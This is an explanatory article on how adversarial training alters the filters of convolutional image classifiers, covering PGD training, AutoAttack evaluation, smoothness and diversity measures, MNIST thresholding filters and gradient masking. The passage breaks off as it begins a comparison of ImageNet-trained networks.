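# How adversarial training changes the shapes and diversity of learned convolutional filters

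## Convolutional filters, adversarial training and how filters are measured

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that processes its input with small grids of numbers called filters. Training adjusts the filters and the network's other weights until the network labels its training images well, so the final filters depend on those images. Adversarial training replaces ordinary images with ones that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network's answers as wrong as possible. It is the most widely studied defence against inputs designed to fool a classifier.

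Standard and adversarial training produce different filters even in networks of identical design. Calling the adversarially trained filters "smoother and more diverse" is ambiguous, because smoothness and diversity are separate properties, each has more than one formula, and the formulas can give conflicting results for the same filter. This section therefore first defines what a filter does, what adversarial training optimises, and which features of a filter each measure depends on.

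### What a convolution layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution layer turns its input channels into a new set of output channels using filters, which are small grids of weights, most commonly 3×3. To compute one pixel of an output channel, the layer places a 3×3 filter over a patch of one input channel, multiplies each weight by the value under it and adds up the nine products. It does the same in every other input channel, with a different filter for each, then sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. It slides the filters across the input channels to compute the remaining pixels. A function called ReLU usually follows, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

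All the weights of a layer fit into one four-dimensional array $W$, whose size is

$$\text{output channels}\times\text{input channels}\times\text{height}\times\text{width}.$$

The symbols $c_{\text{out}}$ and $c_{\text{in}}$ stand for the numbers of output and input channels. A filter (or kernel) here means a single height-by-width grid. The $c_{\text{in}}$ filters that jointly produce one output channel form a filterbank. (Usage varies: many papers write "filter" for what is here a filterbank. With a greyscale input, which has only one channel, the two coincide.)

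A first layer with three input and 16 output channels has 48 filters, few enough to print on a page and inspect by eye. A layer with 640 input and 640 output channels, an ordinary width late in a large network, has 409,600 filters and about 3.7 million weights. Inspecting a random sample of these filters is still worthwhile, but any claim about the whole layer needs a statistic.

In a standard model, meaning one trained on ordinary images, the first layers learn familiar features. Gavrikov and Keuper recount in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) that Yosinski and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and concluded that early layers form much the same features whatever the task or dataset. Deeper layers become more specialised to the dataset. Some early features resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of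 parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim. These filters respond strongly to an edge or stripe of matching direction and width. Other early features are colour blobs, which respond to a patch of one colour against another. The stripes are easy to see in networks for ImageNet, which usually begin with larger filters. A 3×3 filter has little room for stripes, so an oriented edge filter of that size may be only a column of negative weights beside a column of positive ones.

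### Adversarial examples and the training objective

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define such inputs as follows. Let $g$ be a classifier that gives an image a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Choose a distance $d$ and a budget $\epsilon$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

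$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad d(x,z)\le\epsilon,$$

and $z$ is still a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. The distance and the budget together fix the threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make.

The usual distances are norms of the difference $z-x$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. These budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead use all of it to shift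 one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. So a network that resists faint patterns spread over the whole image does not necessarily resist concentrated changes, and there is no reason to assume that training against the two kinds of attack produces the same filters.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work has adopted. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$; the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

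$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to defend against it. If the inner loss were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could produce a large loss.

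Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead. In the ℓ∞ case each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

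with step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest permitted one, which for ℓ∞ only means clipping each pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. (The method climbs the loss; it "descends" only in the sense that it descends the negative of the loss.) For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.

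Each training step adds a random perturbation within the budget to every image in a batch, runs PGD from there, and updates the weights on the resulting images as though they were ordinary data. The update needs justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the exact maximiser gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because ReLU has a kink and PGD finds only local maxima. The evidence that the procedure works anyway is experimental. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image ended at tightly clustered loss values.

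Adversarial training made networks much more robust but substantially reduced their accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network with ordinary training scored 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images (its clean accuracy) and 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, the same design scored 87.3% and 45.8%. High accuracy under one attack does not guarantee robustness to others. A network trained on FGSM images scored 95.1% on FGSM-attacked images, better than its 90.3% on clean ones, but 0.0% under PGD, because it had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Network size also mattered, since very small networks that learned MNIST well from ordinary images collapsed under PGD training and gave every image the same label.

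### Measuring robustness: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under attack within the threat model. Any real attack gives only an upper estimate of it, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. With gradient masking, the model's gradients vanish or point the attack in the wrong direction, so PGD stalls and the model looks far more robust than it is.

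Croce and Hein show how easily this happens with the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiply all of a network's output scores by a large constant. Every decision stays the same, since the highest score is still the highest, but the network's stated confidence moves towards 100%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. They found a published CIFAR-10 model in this condition: the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD had nothing to follow, and merely dividing the scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate estimate. Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio,

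$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{r-t}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $t$ is the score of the true class, $r$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the scores. Rescaling multiplies numerator and denominator alike and cancels.

AutoAttack, the test suite from the same paper, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a variant of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random with up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy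 than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. A study that compares filters of "robust" models therefore depends on their robustness having been checked with a test at least this strong.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does that checking with AutoAttack and publishes many of the models. In April 2026, its highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 73.71%. The model, a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers deep, 16 times the basic width) by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and a standard model has 0.0%.

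AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, which adds one operation to the 73.71% network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the best known attack and places MeanSparse second, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and calls it the most robust model. *VanillaBench* is mainly about the lower clean accuracy of robust models. Where a standard result existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track trailed it by 7.9 points on average. A robust model and a standard model therefore usually differ in clean accuracy as well as robustness, and a difference between their filters could be related to either.

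### Smoothness: frequency response and total variation

Every measure from here on uses only the finished weights. None requires running the network on an image.

Frequency response describes what a filter does to patterns of different fineness. A low spatial frequency is a slow change across the image, such as a gradual shading; the highest frequency that a pixel grid can carry flips from one pixel to the next. Number the positions of a 3×3 filter $F$ from −1 to 1 in each direction, with the centre at (0, 0). Its response at vertical frequency $u$ and horizontal frequency $v$ is

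$$\hat F(u,v)=\sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1}F_{m,n}\,e^{-i(um+vn)},$$

and the magnitude $|\hat F(u,v)|$ is the factor by which the filter strengthens or weakens that pattern. Two points are easy to work out by hand. At zero frequency, $u=v=0$, the response is the plain sum of the weights. At the highest diagonal frequency, $u=v=\pi$, the pattern is a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, and the response is the sum of the centre and corner weights minus the sum of the other four.

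Total variation works on the grid of weights directly and adds up the absolute differences between neighbours:

$$\mathrm{TV}(F)=\sum_{i,j}|F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}|+\sum_{i,j}|F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}|.$$

A 3×3 filter has twelve neighbouring pairs, six vertical and six horizontal. The lower the sum, the smoother the grid.

Consider three filters: a box blur, a single central weight, and a checkerboard with positive corners.

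$$\frac19\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Filter | Response at zero frequency | Response at highest diagonal frequency | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Single central weight | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Checkerboard | 1 | 9 | 24 |

All three filters leave a uniformly grey image unchanged, but they treat fine detail differently. The box blur reduces the finest pattern to a ninth of its strength, because the five positive ninths and four negative ninths in the sum nearly cancel. The checkerboard amplifies the same pattern ninefold, which makes it about the worst filter if an attacker can add faint pixel-level noise. The single central weight copies its input, including the fine detail.

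The single-weight filter in the middle row, which has just one non-zero weight, is about as simple as a filter can be, but it is not smooth because it removes no frequencies. A layer full of such filters looks orderly in a picture, so a finding that filters became simpler does not show that they became smoother. If a network with these filters resists small perturbations, the filters alone cannot be the reason. The bias and ReLU after them, or some later layer, must contribute.

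Total variation has two weaknesses as a measure of smoothness. The first is that it depends on where the weights sit in the grid. A single weight of 1 has four neighbours in the centre but only two in a corner, so moving it from the centre to a corner halves the total variation from 4 to 2. The magnitude of the frequency response stays the same, because the move only shifts the output by a pixel in each direction.

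The second, more serious weakness is that total variation depends on the size of a filter's weights as well as its shape. Halving every weight of the checkerboard lowers its total variation from 24 to 12. Its responses to uniform and fine patterns also halve, from 1 and 9 to 0.5 and 4.5, so its shape and the nine-to-one ratio are unchanged. Dividing the original weights by nine lowers the total variation to about 2.7, below the 4 of the single central weight, although the checkerboard still favours fine patterns nine to one and the single weight does not favour them at all. A network with ReLU can rescale its filters without changing any prediction, for example by halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights. A fall in raw total variation after adversarial training might therefore mean smoother filters, or only smaller weights. Dividing each filter by its largest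 absolute weight before measuring distinguishes the two, as does comparing the filter's responses at different frequencies with one another.

### Near-zero filters, and two meanings of "sparse"

Some filters do next to nothing. In Gavrikov and Keuper, in *CNN Filter DB*, a database of more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public networks, and again in their survey of 71 robust models, the authors treat a filter $F$ as negligible if its largest weight is at most a hundredth of the largest weight in its layer $W$:

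$$\max|F|\le\frac{\max|W|}{100}.$$

A layer's score is the share of its filters that meet this condition. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, a filter counts as near-zero when none of its nine weights exceeds 0.005 in absolute value. The filter's output channel then practically ignores its input channel. Because the threshold scales with the largest weight, the score, unlike total variation, doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. However, a single outsized weight raises the threshold for every other filter in the layer.

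The share of near-zero filters averaged 12% across the database, but it was under 1% in more than half of the layers and over 50% in about a tenth.

Gavrikov and Keuper call these near-zero filters "sparse", and a layer with many of them has high "sparsity". When Mądry and colleagues describe the second-layer weights of a robust network as "relatively sparse", they mean instead that many individual weights are zero, though the remaining filters may be strong. If every filter in a layer has one large weight and eight zeros, the layer is very sparse in the second sense, because eight-ninths of its weights are zero. In the first sense its sparsity is zero, because every filter is well above the threshold. Robust models can therefore be both "less sparse" and "sparser", depending on the definition. The terms "near-zero filter" and "single-weight filter" avoid this ambiguity.

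### Diversity: variance entropy and orthogonality

Variance entropy asks how many different patterns it takes to describe the filters of a layer. The calculation goes through principal component analysis. Write each 3×3 filter as a row of nine numbers and stack all $n=c_{\text{in}}\times c_{\text{out}}$ rows into a table; the 2022 survey leaves out near-zero filters at this point. Subtract the average filter from every row. Then find the 3×3 pattern that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as any one pattern can, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. Nine such patterns, the principal components, suffice to rebuild every filter exactly. If $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the centred table, component $i$ has the variance $a_i=\sigma_i^2/(n-1)$ and the share $\hat a_i=a_i/\sum_j a_j$. The variance entropy is

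$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\log_{10}\hat a_i.$$

The survey mistakenly omits the minus sign from this formula. The sign is needed because the logarithm of a share is never positive, and the survey describes the entropy as non-negative. Gavrikov and Keuper include the minus sign in the database paper.

If one component holds all the variance, $H$ is 0. If all nine hold a ninth each, $H$ is $\log_{10}9\approx0.954$, the maximum for 3×3 filters. For an illustration in between (invented shares, not a measured layer), let one component hold 67% and the other eight split the remaining 33% equally, at 4.125% each:

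$$H=-0.67\log_{10}0.67-8\times0.04125\log_{10}0.04125\approx0.117+0.457\approx0.57.$$

A layer with a 67% first component can score at most 0.57, which it reaches when the remainder is split equally among the other components. Layers in the database averaged 0.69, and scores fell from about 0.75 early in the network to 0.5 at the end.

It would be natural to read a higher value as better. Gavrikov and Keuper treat both ends of the scale as degenerate. Near zero, every filter is roughly one pattern at different strengths, and a few of them could replace the lot. Near the maximum the variance has no preferred direction, and that is how random numbers behave: freshly initialised weights, which have learned nothing, score close to 0.954. To tell when a value is suspiciously high, the authors generated random layers of many sizes, noted the lowest entropy that came up at each size, and fitted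 a curve to those minima:

$$TH(n)=\frac{1.26}{1+e^{-0.89(\log_2 n-2.30)}}-0.31.$$

They call a layer random if its entropy exceeds this threshold, which is about 0.95 for large layers and about 0.89 for a first layer of 48 filters. The measure is less reliable for small layers. With few filters the nine shares are rough estimates, and with fewer than nine filters some components must be empty, so the authors consider the measure informative only when $n$ is much larger than nine. This limits its use for first layers, which are the smallest in a network and where much of the visible change from adversarial training occurs. The authors could not find a comparable threshold for low entropy, so they used what is typical at a given depth.

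Mathematically, entropy is unrelated to smoothness. Rearranging the nine grid positions in the same way for every filter in a layer can make smooth filters jagged, but it doesn't change the singular values of the table, so $H$ stays the same. A layer of single-weight filters scores 0 if all the weights are in the centre, but a large layer of them scores close to the maximum if the weights have random positions and signs, even though each filter is just as simple.

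Orthogonality compares whole filterbanks. String out the weights of each filterbank into one long row, scale the row to length 1, and let $W$ now stand for the table of these $c_{\text{out}}$ rows. The score is

$$1-\frac{\lVert WW^{T}-I\rVert_1}{c_{\text{out}}(c_{\text{out}}-1)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Each entry of $WW^T$ is the cosine of the angle between two filterbanks. Subtracting $I$ removes the comparison of each filterbank with itself, so the score is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between different filterbanks: 1 if all are at right angles, 0 if all are parallel. Treat the three example filters as three filterbanks with one input channel each. The single weight has a cosine of 1/3 with the box blur and also with the checkerboard, and those two have a cosine of 1/9 with each other. The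 average is 7/27, and the layer scores about 0.74.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared filterbanks rather than single filters because comparing every pair of filters would have taken too much computation. They regard orthogonality as desirable because it helps gradients propagate and produces varied outputs. The formula takes an absolute value, so it counts a filterbank and its exact negative as parallel and therefore redundant. After a ReLU, however, the two can carry different information, since one responds where the image goes from dark to light and the other where it goes from light to dark.

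Layer width also affects the orthogonality score. Random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ for rows of $D$ weights. Random filterbanks would score around 0.85 with three input channels ($D=27$) and around 0.99 with 640 ($D=5{,}760$). Part of any rise in orthogonality with depth would therefore occur without training, simply because the layers get wider. The informative comparison is between the same layer of a standard and a robust model with the same architecture.

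The survey also uses a measure that compares two sets of filters and gives neither a score of its own. It first divides each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only shape counts, and expresses all filters in a shared set of nine principal components. Each filter then has nine coefficients, one for each component. For every component $i$ the method takes the distribution of coefficients in the one set, $P_i$, and in the other, $Q_i$, and adds up their symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

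$$\sum_i w_i\sum_x\big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)},$$

with the weight $w_i$ equal to the share of variance that component $i$ explains. Identical distributions give 0, and there is no upper limit. The number shows how much the filter shapes of two groups of models differ, but not in what respect: a shift towards blurs and an equally large shift towards checkerboards could give the same value.

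## Inspection of small networks: single-weight filters on handwritten digits

Some robust networks are small enough to inspect weight by weight. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues did this for three networks trained on MNIST, one standard and two robust. The robust networks had the same design and were trained the same way, against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, so they differed only in their random initial weights. They were the "public" and "secret" models of a challenge that invited other researchers to attack them.

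The network has two convolution layers with 5×5 filters and 32 and 64 output channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. MNIST images have a single channel, so the first layer has only 32 filters. With ordinary training, the network reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under the one-step FGSM attack. With adversarial training, it reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points.

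### What changed in each layer

No first-layer filter of the standard network stood out. The robust networks used only three of their 32 filters, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. The other 29 were not exactly zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) examined the same first layer in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and described these filters as having very small norm.

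If all 29 count as near-zero filters, they make up 29/32, or about 91%, of the layer, compared with an average of 12% in Gavrikov and Keuper's database. By this measure, adversarial training made the first layer far more degenerate. It also did not make the layer smoother, because single-weight filters remove no frequencies.

The second layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 filters, but only the 192 that take input from one of the three active channels can matter much. Mądry and colleagues confirmed that the others were irrelevant. Many weights in this layer were close to zero, but the weights spanned a much wider range than in the standard network.

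In the output layer, the weights looked roughly alike in all three networks, but the class biases did not. A class bias is a constant that the network adds to a digit's score regardless of the image. In both robust networks, these constants were far from uniform and followed a similar pattern across the ten digits. The paper suggests, but does not test, that some digits are especially easy to attack, so predicting them more cautiously helps.

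Two networks with different random starts learned the same arrangement, so it is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. But both networks used the same architecture, dataset and threat model.

### How a single weight becomes a threshold

If only one of a filter's 25 weights is non-zero, the filter's output is that weight, $\alpha$, times the value $x$ of one pixel. The layer then adds a bias, here a negative one, $-\beta$, and applies ReLU:

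$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta).$$

With $\alpha>0$, this is a thresholding filter whose output is zero for pixel values up to $\beta/\alpha$ and increases linearly above that. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a pixel from $x$ to at most $x+\epsilon$, so the output for any pixel below $\beta/\alpha-\epsilon$ stays zero under attack. Mądry and colleagues give this limit as $\beta-\epsilon$, which is correct for $\alpha=1$; for other values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ must first be divided by $\alpha$ to convert it into pixel units.

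Tramèr and Boneh read the constants off the secret model. Its three filters are approximately

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7)).$$

The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, which are $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ for the budget used in training. Take the second and third filters and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, within the permitted range of 0 to 1:

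| Pixel | Range under attack | Output of 1.34 filter: clean / attacked | Output of 0.86 filter: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.35 | 0 / 0 to 0.067 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.268 / 0 to 0.67 | 0 / 0 to 0.086 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.938 / 0.536 to 0.938 | 0.258 / 0 to 0.258 |

An attack can raise a black pixel exactly to the lower threshold but not above it, so it has no effect on the filter's output. If the pixel is slightly brighter, the attack changes the output slightly. The attacker can also dim white pixels, but even then the filter with weight 1.34 outputs at least 0.536, compared with zero for an attacked black pixel. Grey pixels have effectively no protection.

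This suits MNIST because few of its pixels are grey. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of them are near 0 and 8% near 1, which is about 640 nearly black pixels and 60 nearly white ones in a 784-pixel image. An attacker could add about three times the white pixels' total brightness by brightening every dark pixel by 0.3, but the thresholds remove almost all of it.

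Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved something similar for an idealised dataset. Every pixel is −1 or +1, and it agrees with a fixed template for its class with a probability only slightly above one half, $1/2+\tau$. A linear classifier has to add up weak evidence from many pixels, averaging $2\tau$ per pixel. An attacker who shifts every pixel by more than $3\tau$ makes any linear classifier wrong at least a sixth of the time, however much data it was trained on. Rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 before classifying removes every perturbation smaller than 1. With this rounding, a classifier trained on a single example can, with high probability, keep its error under attack to at most 1%, provided $\tau$ is not too small for the number of pixels.

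### Thresholds built in by hand

Mądry and colleagues tested whether thresholds, a concentrated second layer and uneven class biases were enough to make a network robust. They built these features into models without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every image in the test set.

That is strong evidence that the visible changes, as reproduced, were not sufficient, but weaker evidence against thresholding itself. The appendix gives no details of the construction, and two later experiments with thresholds set before training had much better results.

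Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first convolution layer with two fixed channels, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\epsilon))$, and trained the remaining layers. On MNIST this gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at a budget of 0.1, with no other change to the architecture or the training algorithm. When combined with adversarial training, the fixed layer let networks reach a given robust accuracy with far fewer training images.

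In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) went further and rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 in training and testing. At the full budget of 0.3, their network kept 64% accuracy under the best of many attacks, compared with 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 0% for an ordinary one.

White pixels may explain part of the difference. Rounding at 0.5 protects both black and white pixels from a change of 0.3. A ReLU threshold protects only black pixels, and in the table above the output for a white pixel still varies between 0.536 and 0.938. Later layers trained only on clean digits have not been adjusted to that variation, whereas adversarial training adjusts them to it. The variation is smaller at a budget of 0.1, which would fit the fixed layer's better result there. Nobody has tested this explanation on the hand-built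 models, but if it is correct, much of the robustness is in later layers, where it is harder to see.

The benefit of thresholding filters also depends on the images. When Schmidt and colleagues put these filters into networks for CIFAR-10, they saw no significant difference from the standard architecture. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so an attacker can still push many pixels across a fixed cut-off. The MNIST networks therefore show one solution that adversarial training can find on suitable data, and give little reason to expect the same filters in a network for photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper nevertheless found thresholding filters in robust CIFAR models.

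Thresholding can cause errors even on digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that thresholds its input and so withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Some altered digits that people read as a different number become identical to the original after thresholding, so the model gives them the original's label with high confidence.

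### Other threat models and gradient masking

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ1 budget of 10, which is enough to turn ten black pixels white, and an ℓ2 budget of 2, which is enough for four. These changes exceed a threshold of 0.3, but PGD rarely finds them. The thresholding filters are inactive at black pixels, so their output is flat there and the gradient gives almost no information about which pixels are worth changing.

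This problem is less severe for the ℓ∞ attack. Within a budget of 0.3, black and white pixels stay on the same side of each threshold, so the large filters do not switch on or off and the loss is smooth, though rather flat. The same network can therefore be robust to ℓ∞ attacks but only appear robust to the others.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their network had good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5, but they had measured this with PGD, and the network proved less robust under a different attack. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label and no gradient, and fooled the network on half the images with perturbations of 1.4 or less. When an attacker could change pixels arbitrarily, changing four was enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for an ordinary network. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, which combined all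 their attack methods, an ℓ∞-trained network kept 12.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 11.3% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for a standard network. They explained the gap between attacks by inspecting the first layer, which is perhaps the most useful result of inspection here.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained the same architecture separately against each kind of attack. The ℓ∞ model again had single-weight filters, "many" of them this time. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 models had none. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, with PGD beside a decision-based attack in each norm (the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1, the Boundary Attack for ℓ2):

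| Trained against | Single-weight filters | ℓ1: PGD | ℓ1: Pointwise | ℓ2: PGD | ℓ2: Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | many | 61.8% | 5.3% | 68.8% | 18.2% |
| ℓ2 | none | 51.1% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| ℓ1 | none | 74.6% | 89.1% | 38.7% | 62.1% |

PGD is the stronger attack against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 models, as expected when gradients are informative. Against the ℓ∞ model, PGD is much weaker than the other attack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

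Even for one small network on one dataset, whether adversarial training produces single-weight filters depends on the threat model and the path of training. The dual-norm argument offers a reason the threat model matters, because an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier can reduce its margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. As for the path of training, Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞ model was 78.1% accurate against ℓ2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the model they had trained on that attack. Thresholding would have lowered the ℓ2 model's training loss, but gradient descent found another solution that was far more robust to other ℓ2 attacks.

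Training against all three norms at once gives intermediate results. Maini and colleagues compared training on the most damaging attack for each image (MAX), training on all the attacks (AVG), and their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses the most damaging norm at every step of a single attack. Under the ℓ1 Pointwise Attack, accuracy was 65.3% for MAX, 45.4% for AVG and 70.7% for MSD. Changing the relative step sizes reduced the number of single-weight filters in MSD models and improved their accuracy against decision-based attacks, but it hardly affected the filters in MAX and AVG models. Those models had fewer single-weight filters and resisted decision-based attacks reasonably well only after the researchers strengthened the ℓ1 attack by other means and, for MAX, also stopped training after four epochs.

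Maini and colleagues warn against using the number of single-weight filters to measure the degree of gradient masking. The filters and the weakness often occurred together, but the number of filters had no consistent relation to final accuracy or to whether gradients were masked, and a model could have more of them than another and still do better against decision-based attacks. The researchers' adjustments also changed the attacks used in training, which could have altered the filters and the robustness independently, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the filters from that of the training.

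## Matched pairs of networks: smoother first-layer filters

Networks for colour photographs have too many weights to inspect one by one, and their filters depend on the architecture as well as the training. Several groups have therefore compared matched pairs, in which a standard and a robust network share the same architecture. Most of these comparisons focus on the first layer and describe the robust network's filters there as smoother. The groups mostly judged smoothness by eye, and the one study that measured it found less smooth filters in the robust network of a ResNet-50 pair.

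### CIFAR-10: 48 small filters

In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) first used a Fourier transform to split each image into a low-frequency part, which looks much like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely make out. For some test images, a standard network gave the right label when given only the high-frequency part and a wrong label when given only the low-frequency part. If a network relies on such faint content, an attacker can exploit that by altering the content without anyone noticing.

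Wang and colleagues connect images to filters by arguing that a filter with similar neighbouring weights responds weakly to high frequencies and so removes fine detail. They warn that this argument may hold only in the first layer, because deeper filters do not act on the image directly.

Two effects support this warning. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, and the resulting sharp corners add frequencies that the image did not contain. Many networks also shrink the grid in later layers, so neighbouring positions in a late channel correspond to points many pixels apart in the image. A jagged filter deep in a network may therefore respond to something coarse in the image, and a smooth one does not necessarily block pixel-level noise.

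Wang and colleagues compared the first layers of two ResNets, networks with shortcut connections that let the signal bypass some layers. The standard one had 85.6% clean accuracy and 0.3% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03. The robust one had 70.7% and 40.3%. Each first layer had three input and 16 output channels, giving 48 filters of 3×3 weights. In coloured grids of these filters, neighbouring weights shared a colour more often in the robust network. The researchers say this pattern may not be very clear in such small grids and is easier to see in another architecture with 5×5 filters.

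A flat patch of colour, though, could be either a blur, with nine similar large weights, or a near-zero filter, with nine similar tiny ones. In the robust MNIST networks, 29 of the 32 first-layer filters were near zero, and they would have looked smooth on a colour scale shared by the whole layer. Researchers comparing filters by eye can miss this difference unless they first rescale every filter to the same maximum.

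### ImageNet: total variation in three pairs

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) give the fullest comparison of weights in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, which covers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The first-layer filters are 11×11 in AlexNet and 7×7 in the other two, so they have much more room for a visible pattern than 3×3 filters.

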